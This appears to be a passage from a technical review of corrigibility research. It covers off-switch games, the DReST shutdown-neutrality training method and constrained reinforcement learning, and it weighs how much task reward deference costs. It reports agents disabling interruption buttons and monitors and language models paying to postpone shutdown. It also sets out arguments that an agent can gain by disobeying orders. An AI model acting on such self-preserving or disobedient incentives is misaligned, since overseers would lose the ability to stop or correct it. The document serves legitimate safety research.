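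Over many steps, the ranking works only if the agent discounts future rewards heavily, since later rewards could otherwise outweigh a safety violation now. The multi-step theorem in Nayebi's July 2025 version requires the safety margin for each objective to exceed the most that the agent could gain afterwards. Once the discount factor γ reaches 0.5, raising the weight on deference can no longer make the margin large enough. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards in that case, so that any reward above a limit counts the same as the limit. Clipping task rewards would also make it harder for the agent to distinguish a good outcome from an excellent one.

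The condition for low impact is even stricter. Its safety margin is at most its own weight, the smallest of the four safety weights. The bound on later gains is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, so without clipping, all the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A γ that low reduces a reward two steps away to about 1 percent of its full value and weakens the theorem's limit on the probability of a safety violation. Over ten steps with γ = 0.1, that limit multiplies the agent's learning and planning errors by about 1.1 billion.

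The multi-step theorem also includes a guarantee about human benefit, which compares the agent's return with the return from shutting down at the start. It ensures a benefit only if the expected task reward at every step is B, the maximum possible. If the maximum is 10, the agent can expect at least 5 at every step, γ is 0.1 and learning is perfect, the guarantee still allows the agent to do worse than an immediate shutdown by about 5.6.

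## When accepting correction improves the outcome

In the earlier examples, the agent loses training reward. Operators care about the true reward, meaning the value of the outcome to them. They often ask an agent to stop because of something the training reward leaves out.

### The button example in true reward

In the button example, the agent's own reward is 5 if it accepts shutdown and 9 if it disables it. Suppose that every shutdown request is warranted because somebody is working at the target, and that an agent which arrives anyway does harm worth 20 instead of earning 10. Accepting shutdown still returns 5. Disabling it returns

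0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) − 1 = −6

By the agent's own reward, corrigibility costs 4. In true reward, the operators gain 11 from it.

Accepting shutdown can increase true reward even if some requests are mistaken. If a share w of requests is warranted, and continuing would have earned 10 in the other cases, disabling shutdown returns 9 − 15w in true reward. This is less than the 5 earned by accepting shutdown when more than about 27 percent of requests are warranted.

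### The value of deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* models an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. The agent can take one particular action immediately, bypassing its off switch, propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the agent off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The human knows what the action is worth.

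Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately returns 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring returns 6.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the agent believes, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. An agent that understands this defers voluntarily, so requiring it to defer doesn't lower its return. But an agent that replaced its uncertainty about the action's value with the average would treat the action as worth 2 and count a shutdown only as a loss of 2. Making that agent defer raises the true return by 4.

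Deferring helps only because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If a faulty switch stopped the agent 40 percent of the time at random, waiting would return 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, less than the 2 from acting.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring returns

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is worse than acting once e exceeds 0.4. The threshold falls as the agent becomes more certain that the action is good.

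| Probability that the action is good | Return from acting | Return from deferring, no errors | Return from deferring, 10% errors | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

With equal stakes on both sides, the agent should defer only if the overseer is wrong less often than the agent would be by acting. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler has poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off switch would make the outcome worse.

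The threshold also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the action has a 95 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 percent chance of being worth −100, acting returns 4.5 on average and deferring returns 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the overseer's error rate. The agent should then defer unless e exceeds about 34 percent.

People may also be more careful when more is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human approves an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. With β = 10, the human errs 27 percent of the time when 10 units are at stake, but almost never when 100 are.

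Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the error rate to differ between good and bad actions. If the overseer in the first example wrongly stops a share s of good actions and wrongly approves a share r of bad ones, deferring returns

6(1 − s) − 4r

Deferring to an overseer who approves everything (s = 0, r = 1) returns 2, the same as acting. Wrongful approvals can therefore cancel the benefit of deferring, but only wrongful stops can make deferring worse than acting. If the overseer stops every bad action, deferring is worse only when the overseer also stops more than two thirds of good actions.

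Wrongful approvals may be the more common error in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests. Both shortcuts make it easier to approve bad work.

### When the agent misunderstands what people want

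*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders in general rather than shutdown alone. In each round, a human who knows the true reward orders an action. The agent estimates the reward from the orders so far and decides whether to obey. The paper defines the autonomy advantage as the extra reward the agent earns compared with following every order.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that blind obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, an agent with a correct model of the human can do better by disobeying some orders, so forcing it to obey lowers even the true reward. The loss is eventually larger when the human is less rational, although the agent also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

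Accepting correction can improve performance when the agent's model is missing something the human cares about. Suppose a warehouse robot's model covers speed and energy use but not breakages, and an operator orders it to take a longer, smoother route with a fragile load. No weighting of speed and energy makes that route the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and disobeys. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents whose models lacked relevant features could earn less than blindly obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features did less harm, and agents with them still eventually reached the maximum advantage over obedient agents.

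Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The agent obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often its model can account for an order considered alone. If the model often can't, the agent keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not reduce the eventual reward when no features were missing.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the agent's model of the reward can also remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose that in the off-switch game a good action returns 10, a bad one returns −10, and shutdown returns 0. The agent is 95 percent sure that its action is good, but the true probability is 60 percent, and the overseer errs 10 percent of the time. The agent calculates that a rule requiring it to defer would lower its expected return from 9 to 8.5, when the rule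 would actually raise it from 2 to 5.

Carey therefore argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. A constraint against interfering with shutdown fits this approach better than an incentive based on uncertainty, because it doesn't require the agent to estimate the human's preferences correctly.

Designers could instead make the agent less certain than its evidence justifies, so that it defers more often, but this also lowers the return. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time but believes it is right 60 percent of the time would defer to the same overseer and earn 8.5 instead of 9. In simulations, *The Off-Switch Game* finds that the return is highest when the agent's uncertainty matches its evidence, and that encouraging deference lowers the return more when the agent has more actions to choose from. Suppose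 only one of ten actions is worth +10 and the others do harm. An agent that cannot tell them apart would propose the good one a tenth of the time, so it would earn only 1 on average even with a perfect overseer.

### When the overseer sees less than the agent

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that should delete files from a user's computer. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

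| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0. The average return is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average return rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Always deferring therefore lowers the average return by 0.75, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

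The assistant can remove this loss by telling the user, in a single message, which type of code it has. The user can then approve only the two matching combinations, and always deferring returns (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Nayebi's agent, which ranks deference above its task, can send truthful messages, so it could avoid the loss the same way.

Giving the overseer more information can widen the gap in return between always deferring and the best policy. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, always asking is optimal and returns 1. When the user sees the full version number, always asking returns 7/6, but the best policy runs one type of code without asking and returns 8/6. Both returns have risen, but the gap has grown from zero to 1/6, so a designer who looked only at the gap could wrongly conclude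 that the extra information had hurt performance.

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which an agent learning human values shuts down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know everything the human observes, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. The assistant in the file example fails the first of these conditions because it can't see the version number.

### When the game has more than one round

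Over several rounds, shutting down also ends any chance to try something else. Suppose a perfect overseer rejects an agent's first proposal by telling it to shut down, with 50 rounds left. The agent has another action that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 in each round. If the agent ignores the command, does nothing, and then proposes the other action, its expected reward is 0.5 × 50 = 25, compared with 0 for shutting down. In this game, obedience therefore lowers expected true reward by 25, and even an agent with exactly the human's goals would ignore the command.

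The problem arises because the human can reject a proposal only by shutting the agent down. If the human can also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent running, a human who never makes mistakes will choose shutdown only when no other action is worth trying. The agent then loses nothing by obeying. But if the human might choose shutdown by mistake, the agent may again expect to do better by ignoring the command.

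The human is more likely to make such mistakes when judging a long plan than when judging a single step. The agent could ask about each step separately, but the number of questions would grow with the length of the task.

### When asking takes time

If asking takes 1 unit of the human's time, an agent that is 60 percent sure of its action still gains 3 by deferring to a perfect overseer, while one that is 95 percent sure loses 0.5. Requiring every agent to ask about every action therefore helps in some cases and hurts in others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences. It recommends that humans make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is.

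Asking about everything can also make the questions useless. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The robot can detect whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but the operator can't. The bracket is unsound 30 percent of the time. To an operator who cares about accidents, the action is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. Asking a question subtracts 100 from the payoff.

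If the robot always asks, the operator learns nothing about the bracket from the question. The operator expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and approves. The rule lowers the payoff by 100 each time and prevents no accidents.

If the robot asks only when the bracket is unsound, and the operator knows this, the operator takes the question as a warning and stops the robot. Tong assumes a 50 percent chance that the operator has different priorities and would let the robot continue anyway. Even so, asking selectively gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average compared with never asking.

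The selective robot deliberately causes its own shutdown, which conflicts with the requirement that an agent have no incentive to do so. Thorstad drops this requirement because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In Tong's example, enforcing the requirement would prevent the warning and leave the operators worse off by 96.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proves a limit on how much task reward an agent can lose under selective oversight. If each correction lowers the expected return by at most ε compared with the agent's original policy, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ). The paper trains an agent in a grid with γ = 0.99. At that value, an ε of 0.1 allows a loss of 10, the entire reward for reaching the goal. The limit covers shutdown only if stopping earns almost as much of the original reward as continuing,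 so it doesn't cover the request in the warehouse, where stopping loses 10.

One experiment tested whether language models could learn when to ask for oversight. Two copies of a model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human in simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the guest list was ambiguous. Training penalised harmful actions and unnecessary questions. Afterwards, the agent asked for oversight in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones, and average reward on new tasks rose from about −20 to 8.4. In these simulations, a request for oversight followed by a review always prevented harm. Real overseers make mistakes, which would reduce the gain.

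## Experiments on agents trained to accept shutdown or correction

Researchers can measure how much corrigibility reduces performance by training two agents on the same task, teaching only one to accept shutdown, and comparing their returns over whole episodes. Several published experiments train such pairs, but most use scores that exclude the reward an agent loses by stopping.

The agents also need an opportunity to interfere with shutdown. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the shutdown request had already arrived, so a model that would manipulate its operator into never sending one would still count as fully compliant. In a gridworld, researchers can put the off switch within the agent's reach and count how often the agent disables it.

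### The first interruption test

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in the original warehouse. One used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. The other used Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. After a million steps of training, the A2C agent had learned to press the button that disables interruptions, while the Rainbow agent ignored interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts for Q-learning. The researchers excluded the worst five of each agent's 20 training runs because A2C was unstable.

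Rainbow's result depended on a detail of the code. During an interruption, the environment replaced the agent's intended move with a different one. Rainbow could ignore interruptions only if it learned from the move actually made, and Leike and colleagues had to change their program to ensure this. An ordinary programming choice can therefore remove an algorithm's theoretical guarantee.

The two agents differed by just 4 points on Leike and colleagues' measure, which counts only uninterrupted episodes, but by much more in training reward. An interrupted agent loses 1 point per step until the episode ends after 100 steps, so an interruption changes a positive return to about −100. Interruptions stop half of the episodes on the direct route, so its average return is more than 50 points lower than that of the route over the button.

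### Hudson's gridworld experiments

Hudson extended the warehouse to test the corrigibility transformation. This transformation rewards the agent as though it had refused a request and adds a bonus for accepting. The new version has two shutdown tiles, each with its own button to disable it. One tile represents requests sent through the operators' designated channel, and the other represents a shutdown from any other source. The agent should disable only the second tile. Each active tile triggers a shutdown 90 percent of the time, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 32.

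Hudson trained the agents in five ways, with 64 runs of each. The table shows results for agents trained in four of these ways, tested with both tiles active. The fifth, a small reward for accepting requests, gave almost the same results as ordinary training.

| Training | Blocked requests with the button | Refused a request | Accepted a request | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 78% | 6% | 88% |
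| Reward of 128 for accepting | 11% | 75% | 9% | 86% |
| No option to refuse | 63% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3% | 0% | 89% | 11% |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every request, so they reached the goal in only 11 percent of runs. They earned an average undiscounted reward of 3.5 for reaching the goal, compared with 28 for the ordinary agents. This loss is unavoidable when requests are so common, since an agent that never interferes can reach the goal only about 10 percent of the time. When the designated tile was off and no requests could arrive through it, the transformed agents always reached the goal, and the ordinary agents reached it at least 98 percent of the time. Both results fit Hudson's theorem, in which reward counts only up to the first request.

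Removing the option to refuse shutdown lowered performance, and no agent accepted a shutdown. Most of these agents went to the button instead, and fewer than half reached the goal. An operator who tracked only refusals would have seen no sign of a problem.

The agents may not have learned the best policies for their rewards. An agent that earns 128 for accepting a request should keep stepping back onto the tile until a request arrives, but none of these agents did. Each agent learned from 512 demonstrations and 1,024 of its own episodes, and longer training might have changed its behaviour.

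Hudson's second experiment tested whether agents would accept a new goal. An agent earned a reward of 1 for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it was usually asked to switch to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, agents with ordinary training refused about 95 percent of these requests, while transformed agents accepted about 98 percent. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. They picked 0.33 of these per run, compared with 7.82 for the ordinary agents, and 5.44 ripe fruit, compared with 8.09.

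Where fruit was plentiful, a reward of 64 for accepting the new goal worked almost as well as the transformation. Where it was scarce, agents with this reward accepted an update in 74 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent for the transformed agents. The rewarded agents also tended to ignore a ripe fruit next to them and look for a supervised one.

The new policy's training reward was 1 for each ripe fruit and −1 for each unripe one. By that standard, the ordinary agents scored about zero at best, because they picked 8.09 ripe fruit and 7.87 unripe ones. Accepting the update could therefore improve the outcome for the operators while lowering the agent's original reward. The published fruit counts for the transformed agents appear to stop at the update, after two or three steps, so they don't show how large the improvement was.

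### A test with language models

Hudson also tried the transformation on three language models, changing only their instructions. The models worked on coding problems under a monitor that could trigger a shutdown and that they could disable. They disabled the monitor in 73 percent of attempts when given the original goal, but in only 1 percent when given a description of the transformed goal. Their behaviour on the task itself barely changed.

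The second set of instructions explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor, so the result mainly shows that they followed an instruction. It also doesn't measure the performance cost over whole episodes. The monitor flagged almost every attempt, so if the shutdowns had taken effect, models that left the monitor on would have delivered almost no code. Hudson expects that training on the transformed goal would make the behaviour more robust, but has not tested this on language models.

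### How DReST rewards agents for varying their running time

Another approach targets an agent's preference for running longer. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested it on simple agents in small gridworlds in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They used a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run from start to shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

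DReST is meant to produce an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. The intended agent therefore picks the length of its trajectory at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

During training, the agent goes through the same grid, with its coins and delay button, many times in a row and can't remember its earlier runs. In run number i of the series, collecting a coin of value c earns

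λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of possible lengths, n is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, and m is the most any policy could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

Suppose there are two lengths and λ = 0.9, the value that Thornley and colleagues used. An agent that always chooses the long run and collects all it can earns 1 in the first run, 0.95 in the second and 0.90 in the third. Over 32 runs it earns 15.9. An agent that picks each length with equal probability every time earns 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, 32.9, but an agent without memory can't alternate.

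Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises the DReST reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. If the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 4 in a long one, either coin earns a reward of 1 before the discount for repetition, so the training reward no longer reflects that the long run is worth twice as much.

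### The two scores

Thornley and colleagues evaluate agents with two scores:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins collected at length l) / (most coins available at length l)

Both sums run over the possible lengths l, and P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. The coin totals are discounted expected values. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. A neutrality of 0.75 means the agent chooses one length about 79 percent of the time.

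In the main example, an agent could collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or press a button to extend the run and collect one worth 3. After about 131,000 runs, DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.995 and a usefulness of 0.900. Agents trained only to collect coins had a neutrality of 0.199 and a usefulness of 0.936.

Thornley and colleagues conclude that the "shutdownability tax" is small, because DReST agents learned to be useful in about as many runs as ordinary agents. This tax measures the extra training needed. The loss in performance is larger, since an agent that chooses each run length half the time collects at most 2.5 per run before discounting, 17 percent less than the 3 collected by an agent that always extends its run.

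In a complex task, the designer may not know m, the most that an agent could achieve at each length, so Thornley and colleagues also tested the reward without dividing by m. They used a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin of varying value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10.

At a neutrality of 0.5, the agent still chooses one length 89 percent of the time. If the coins are worth 1 and 10 and the agent favours the larger one, it averages about 9, a loss of 10 percent. An agent that split its choices evenly would average 5.5 and lose 45 percent. Leaving the rewards unequal can therefore reduce the performance loss, but only by making the agent less neutral.

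### Neural networks in unfamiliar grids

Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others with different designs. They used A2C and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a related method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, and the results are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Neutrality on test grids | Usefulness on test grids |
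|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PPO | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, A2C | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| DReST, PPO | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| DReST, A2C | 0.769 | 0.742 |

On grids not used in training, DReST agents were 11 percent more useful than ordinary agents when both were trained with PPO, and 17 percent more useful with A2C. On the training grids, the ordinary agents were more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that making random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids, as other forms of randomness in training can do. If so, adding another source of randomness to the ordinary agents' training might close the gap.

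A DReST agent can have a higher usefulness score than an ordinary agent and still collect fewer coins. Suppose a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 4. An ordinary agent that always chooses the long run and collects 66.7 percent of the available coins gets 2.67. A DReST agent that chooses each length half the time and collects 74.2 percent of the coins available at each gets an average of 2.23.

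Training took no longer with DReST. Each DReST agent went through every grid 32 times in a row, so it saw fewer different grids in the same number of steps. Even so, its usefulness on the test grids passed that of the ordinary agents within 10 million steps.

### Language models that choose when to stop

Cullen and colleagues revised their language-model results on 7 October 2026, after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the earlier results. For the new version, they used larger models, randomised the order and let the models reason before answering. They fine-tuned four models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

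In each of the 2,048 training prompts, the model received a task, such as analysing a dataset for an economist, and had to choose a shutdown time and usually the quality of its work. In one prompt, the model could deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10 if it stopped after 50,000 steps, or one scoring 9 or 7 if it stopped after 100,000. DReST rewards a model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9. A model that does this averages 7, 22 percent below the best available score.

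On 500 new prompts about other kinds of task, neutrality ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 after DReST training, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after fine-tuning on the task score alone. Cullen and colleagues estimated neutrality from eight answers per prompt, which makes it look lower than it is. A model that chose each length with equal probability would average only about 0.90. The models kept varying their choices when the options stayed in the same order, so order effects explain little of the result.

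Usefulness was between 0.990 and 0.998 with DReST and at least 0.999 with ordinary fine-tuning. But the models only chose between descriptions of outcomes and never did the work described. The scores therefore show that the models almost always picked the better option for a given shutdown time, but not whether training affected their ability to analyse a dataset.

### Paying to postpone shutdown

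Real agents seldom know exactly how long they will run. Cullen and colleagues therefore tested whether models would accept a lower score in exchange for a better chance of running longer. In one prompt, a model has to summarise a legal case and can first write a script that makes a late shutdown more likely:

| | Chance of late shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
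|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

A model that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent declines, because the script lowers the score at both shutdown times. The rule that Cullen and colleagues take from Thornley's theory makes this precise. The agent chooses option X over option Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

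where u(X | l) is the value of X if the run turns out to have length l. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear, so the agent has no reason to pay to change them. Leaving shutdown alone adds up to 3 + 9 = 12, while writing the script adds up to 1 + 7 = 8. The rule can give some lengths more weight than others, but this would not change the choice here.

Declining lowers the expected score from 5.50 to 5.10, or by about 7 percent. If the same script raised the chance of a late shutdown to 99 percent, the expected score would be 6.94, and declining would lower it by 1.84, or 27 percent.

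The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. The next table gives the share of answers in which they gave something up to influence shutdown, on the main test and on a second test where doing so gained them less.

| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary fine-tuning | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
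| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST reduced how often each model accepted a loss to influence shutdown, but on the main test all four still did so about two thirds of the time or more. These models would violate a strict ban on interfering with shutdown, so their scores don't measure how much such a ban would reduce performance.

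One reason the loss in expected score was small is that DReST only partly changed Qwen's behaviour. In the test with small gains, paying raised the expected score by a median of 0.4 points. If every prompt had offered that gain, DReST would have lowered Qwen's average expected score by about 0.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while never paying would have lowered it by almost 0.3 points.

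Control tests by Cullen and colleagues, each with 200 prompts, suggest that DReST did not reduce these rates simply by making all the models' answers more random. DReST models influenced shutdown in 95 to 100 percent of answers when doing so improved the score at one shutdown time without lowering it at the other, but in only 3 to 8 percent when it lowered both the score at each time and the expected score. They also almost never gave anything up for an earlier shutdown. Randomness alone would have pushed all the rates in these tests closer to 50 percent.

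Two of the results with small gains also suggest that randomness alone doesn't explain the change. Adding randomness to answers that favour one option can bring that option's share down towards 50 percent but not below it, and Qwen and Granite both ended up below 50 percent. In another check, Cullen and colleagues made the original Qwen model's answers more random without further training, and its shutdown choices changed by at most about two percentage points.

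In the controls, the DReST-trained gpt-oss-20b also turned down about 5 percent of the changes that would have improved its score with no downside, compared with less than 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Neutrality doesn't require this small loss. Granite's results are less certain than the others because up to 12 percent of its answers on a test ran past the length limit without a decision.

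### What the usefulness score leaves out

In one of Cullen and colleagues' example grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run. If it presses a button to delay shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An agent that always presses the button averages a return of 4, while a fully neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. Both have a usefulness of 1 because each collects everything available in the time it chose, but the neutral agent's return is 25 percent lower.

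Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They don't use it because an agent could earn the highest score only by always choosing the longer run, and agents that prefer longer runs might resist shutdown.

Thorstad argues that neutral agents carry a high safety tax because they work out how to do best at each possible trajectory length but ignore their ability to change that length. Thorstad compares such an agent to a person who decides not to pay taxes, reasoning that they will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases they would rather have kept the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

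The agent can lose any number of coins, but the share of the best return it can lose is limited if it chooses the episode length directly and rewards are never negative. With two possible lengths, a fully neutral agent that performs optimally at each one chooses the better length half the time, so it keeps at least half of the best return. With ten lengths, it might keep only a tenth.

An agent that can change only the probability of a longer run can lose an even larger share. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries an hour, and its battery has a 0.9 chance of lasting two hours and a 0.1 chance of lasting eight. Charging first would take as long as two deliveries and raise the chance of an eight-hour run to 0.9.

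The robot would average 26 deliveries without charging and 72 with it. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a robot that follows the neutral rule with equal weights doesn't charge, because charging reduces deliveries by two at either run length. It therefore loses 64 percent of the expected return. The designer might avoid this by counting only operator shutdowns as the end of a run, but would then need a training environment that treats flat batteries differently from operator shutdowns.

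### Thornley's case for neutral agents

Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful. As Cullen and colleagues describe the argument, a neutral agent behaves like one that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown. It still pursues its goals, much as people might still make plans if they knew they couldn't change their risk of death. Designers can also train it to prefer finishing a task sooner. In tasks where the agent can't influence how long it runs, neutrality need not reduce the return.

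The size of the loss therefore depends on how often an agent in real use could achieve more by extending its own run, which the experiments don't measure. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents to be neutral under uncertainty and measure how well they pursue their goals overall, without adjusting for the length of the run.

Thorstad also asks whether the performance loss is worth accepting. In Thorstad's view, existing evidence doesn't establish that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe, and designers who are too pessimistic about this can give up performance unnecessarily. This argument concerns the benefits of neutrality and doesn't change how much performance it sacrifices.

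The safety that neutrality provides is also open to question. Thornley and colleagues assume that resisting shutdown always takes some effort, which lowers the agent's performance for at least one run length and doesn't improve it for any other. If resistance took no effort, a neutral agent would have no reason to avoid it. Hudson's method has the same weakness. Neutrality alone also doesn't prevent an agent from creating subagents if they would help it at every run length.

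Hudson also objects that a neutral agent can give a long run the same weight however unlikely it is. After a shutdown command, it might therefore act as if it were certain to keep running, even if the chance of that was tiny.

### Training with an explicit constraint

None of these experiments used a constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the agent within a budget for interference. Cullen and colleagues mention three possible alternatives to DReST: constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep the policy within its budget at every update; a KL penalty for departing from a policy that chooses at random; and a weighted sum of usefulness and neutrality. They chose DReST because calculating usefulness or neutrality exactly requires the transition probabilities of the whole environment, which is practical only in small grids.

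A budget for pressing the delay button would avoid that difficulty, since the training program would only have to count presses. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that presses with probability d can average at most

2(1 − d) + 4d = 2 + 2d

The neutral agent's average return of 3 corresponds to a budget of 0.5. This is 25 percent less than the unconstrained agent's return of 4, and the neutral agent still delays shutdown in half of its runs. A budget of zero lowers the return to 2.

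Thornley and colleagues would not want the agent to stop pressing the button, because they warn that an agent that prefers short runs might give something up to bring its shutdown forward, or misbehave so that its operators stop it. A ban on pressing the button need not create this preference, because it can leave the agent's reward for coins unchanged. Researchers could test this by training agents at several budgets, counting all the coins they collect, and then offering them an earlier shutdown in exchange for coins.

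## Reward lost to other safety constraints

Researchers have trained many agents under limits on other unsafe behaviour, such as driving a robot through hazards. These tests record task reward and unsafe behaviour separately, so they can show how much reward an agent gives up to stay within a limit. For language models, researchers compare general abilities before and after safety training. Neither kind of test involves shutdown, but both show that performance lost to a badly chosen training method can easily be mistaken for an effect of the constraint.

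### How the two standard algorithms work

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, improves a policy in small steps and limits the predicted cost of each step. The agent runs its current policy πₖ for a while and estimates two advantages for every action: how much more reward and how much more cost it brings than the policy's average in that state. In the notation of Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, the next policy π is the solution to

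maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, πₖ) ≤ φ

A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions rely on data from the old policy. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the agent can move to any nearby policy whose predicted cost is at most 5 higher.

The prediction can still be wrong. CPO's theoretical guarantee allows the expected cost after an update to exceed the limit by up to √(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, φ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the allowed excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the guarantee places no effective limit on cost in this example.

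PPO-Lagrangian replaces the limit on each update with an adjustable penalty, λ. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such an agent usually trains one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost. It then updates its policy with PPO, using the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. After each batch of episodes, the training program updates λ with the same rule as in state augmentation. With a step size of 0.01, if an agent averages a cost of 35 against a limit of 25, λ rises by 0.1. Unlike in state augmentation, the agent doesn't observe λ, and λ stops changing when training ends.

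Like other methods that adjust a penalty during training, PPO-Lagrangian tends to produce costs that swing above and below the limit. *CSPO* (2026) presents an algorithm of the same name that adds a second penalty when the agent violates the limit. This penalty is weaker when a small change to the policy would change the cost a lot, which helps the agent return to the limit without overshooting.

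### Return and cost on robot tasks

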